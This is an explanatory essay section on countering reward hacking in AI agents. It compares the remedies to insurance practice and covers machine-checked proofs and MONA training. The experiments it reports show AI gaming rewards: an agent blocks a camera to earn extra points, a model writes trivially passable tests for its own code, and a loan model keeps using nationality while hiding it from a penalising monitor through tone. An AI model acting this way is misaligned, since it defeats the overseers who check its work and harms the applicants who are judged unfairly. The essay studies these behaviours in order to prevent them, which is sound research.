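Even a valid proof may establish the wrong property. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list of names, and asks for a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. She must also require the output to contain exactly the names in the input, and the proof checker cannot detect the omission if she forgets.

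When *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) could not find a proof of a theorem, it searched for a counterexample, and if it found one, it sent the theorem back for review. This catches false theorems, but it can't catch the theorem about the sorting program, which is true but too weak and so has no counterexample.

The developer must therefore write the theorem herself or approve it before the agent starts work. An agent that may choose the theorem is like a shopkeeper who values his own stock. The remedy also works only when someone can define success precisely. That may be possible for a program's output, but nobody can write a theorem stating that a report is useful or that a customer was treated fairly.

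### Rewarding approved steps

Fire insurers turned away owners they distrusted and so never had to pay them for a fire. A developer can similarly reward an action only if a supervisor thinks it is a good idea at the time, regardless of what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues developed a form of this called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary training favours an action if it leads to high reward at any later step. MONA considers only

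reward for the step = immediate reward + supervisor's estimate of how much the step will help later

The supervisor can look far ahead, but must make the estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans that the supervisor understands, but it gains nothing from preparing a trick for later unless the supervisor approves of the preparation.

In one of the experiments, an agent on a small grid had to push a box into a hole to earn 1 point. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. If the agent first blocked the camera with a box, it could push in two boxes and earn 2 points. Blocking the camera earned no immediate points, so MONA did not teach the agent to do it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the difference between ordinary training and MONA using the original researchers' published data. After ordinary training,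 the agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of episodes. After MONA, it never cheated and did what the designers intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

In another experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. A second language model rewarded it for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and it earned further reward when its program passed them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, for example because they all had the same answer. MONA still rewarded the program for passing the tests, but did not credit that reward to the earlier step of writing them. Farquhar and colleagues found that the model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs, as judged by high-quality tests it had never seen.

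They also used MONA on the loan applications, this time with one model that both rewrote the application and made the decision. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor but still used nationality. For one Welsh applicant, it wrote that her income and expenses gave "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, it described the same figures as "leaving very little disposable income". The MONA model did not use nationality, and decided about as well as anyone could without it.

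MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. For example, the model that writes its own tests can still memorise their answers when it writes the program. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the supervisor can judge accurately, so that a trick is more likely to fall within a single step, where the supervisor may notice it. The agent can also gain by misleading the supervisor about whether a step is a good idea.

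The supervisor also must not rely on results. The earlier loan experiment used a fixed copy to try to estimate a summary's value from the decision it led to, and this gave the writer a reason to hide nationality in its tone. An insurer would have had the same problem if it had refused to cover a man but paid his brother whenever the man's shop burned.

The drawback of MONA is that an agent cannot learn a good plan if the supervisor thinks it is a bad one. In 2016 the program AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A supervisor who rated each move in advance would have discouraged that move. But some of the reward lost under MONA had no value to the developer, because it came from easy tests or from using an applicant's nationality.

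An imperfect supervisor may hurt an agent's performance much more than an ideal one. Heath replaced the ideal supervisor in the camera experiment with simple programs that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best of the resulting agents never cheated, but did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. The trial was small, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely succeeds has few chances to cheat, so the trial does not establish that a learned supervisor is safe.

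In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems, and recommended trying better monitoring first. They intended MONA for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate by looking at the results. A developer who can still recognise a bad result has less reason to accept the loss of performance that MONA causes.

### What each remedy requires

These remedies replace the need to prove tampering with a need for other information, which the developer may or may not have.

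| Insurance measure | AI counterpart | What the developer must know or observe |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the payment to the loss | Bounded reward | How much tampering and honest work can each earn, and whether the agent will learn the better plan |
| Make the owner bear part of the loss | Penalty for damage | Which effects are harmful, and when the agent causes them |
| Bar people who can cause the event from holding a policy | Decoupled approval | How good an action is in the long run, and whether tampering affects all ratings equally |
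| Rebuild instead of paying cash | Plans judged by the present reward function | Whether the present function is right, and what the agent's plans will really lead to |
| Stop unsafe ships from sailing | Protected grading | Every route by which the agent could reach the tests, the answers or the grade |
| Make the policyholder prove his interest | Machine-checked proof | A precise statement of everything she wants from the result |
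| Refuse to insure | Reward for approved steps | Whether each step is a good idea, before seeing what it leads to |
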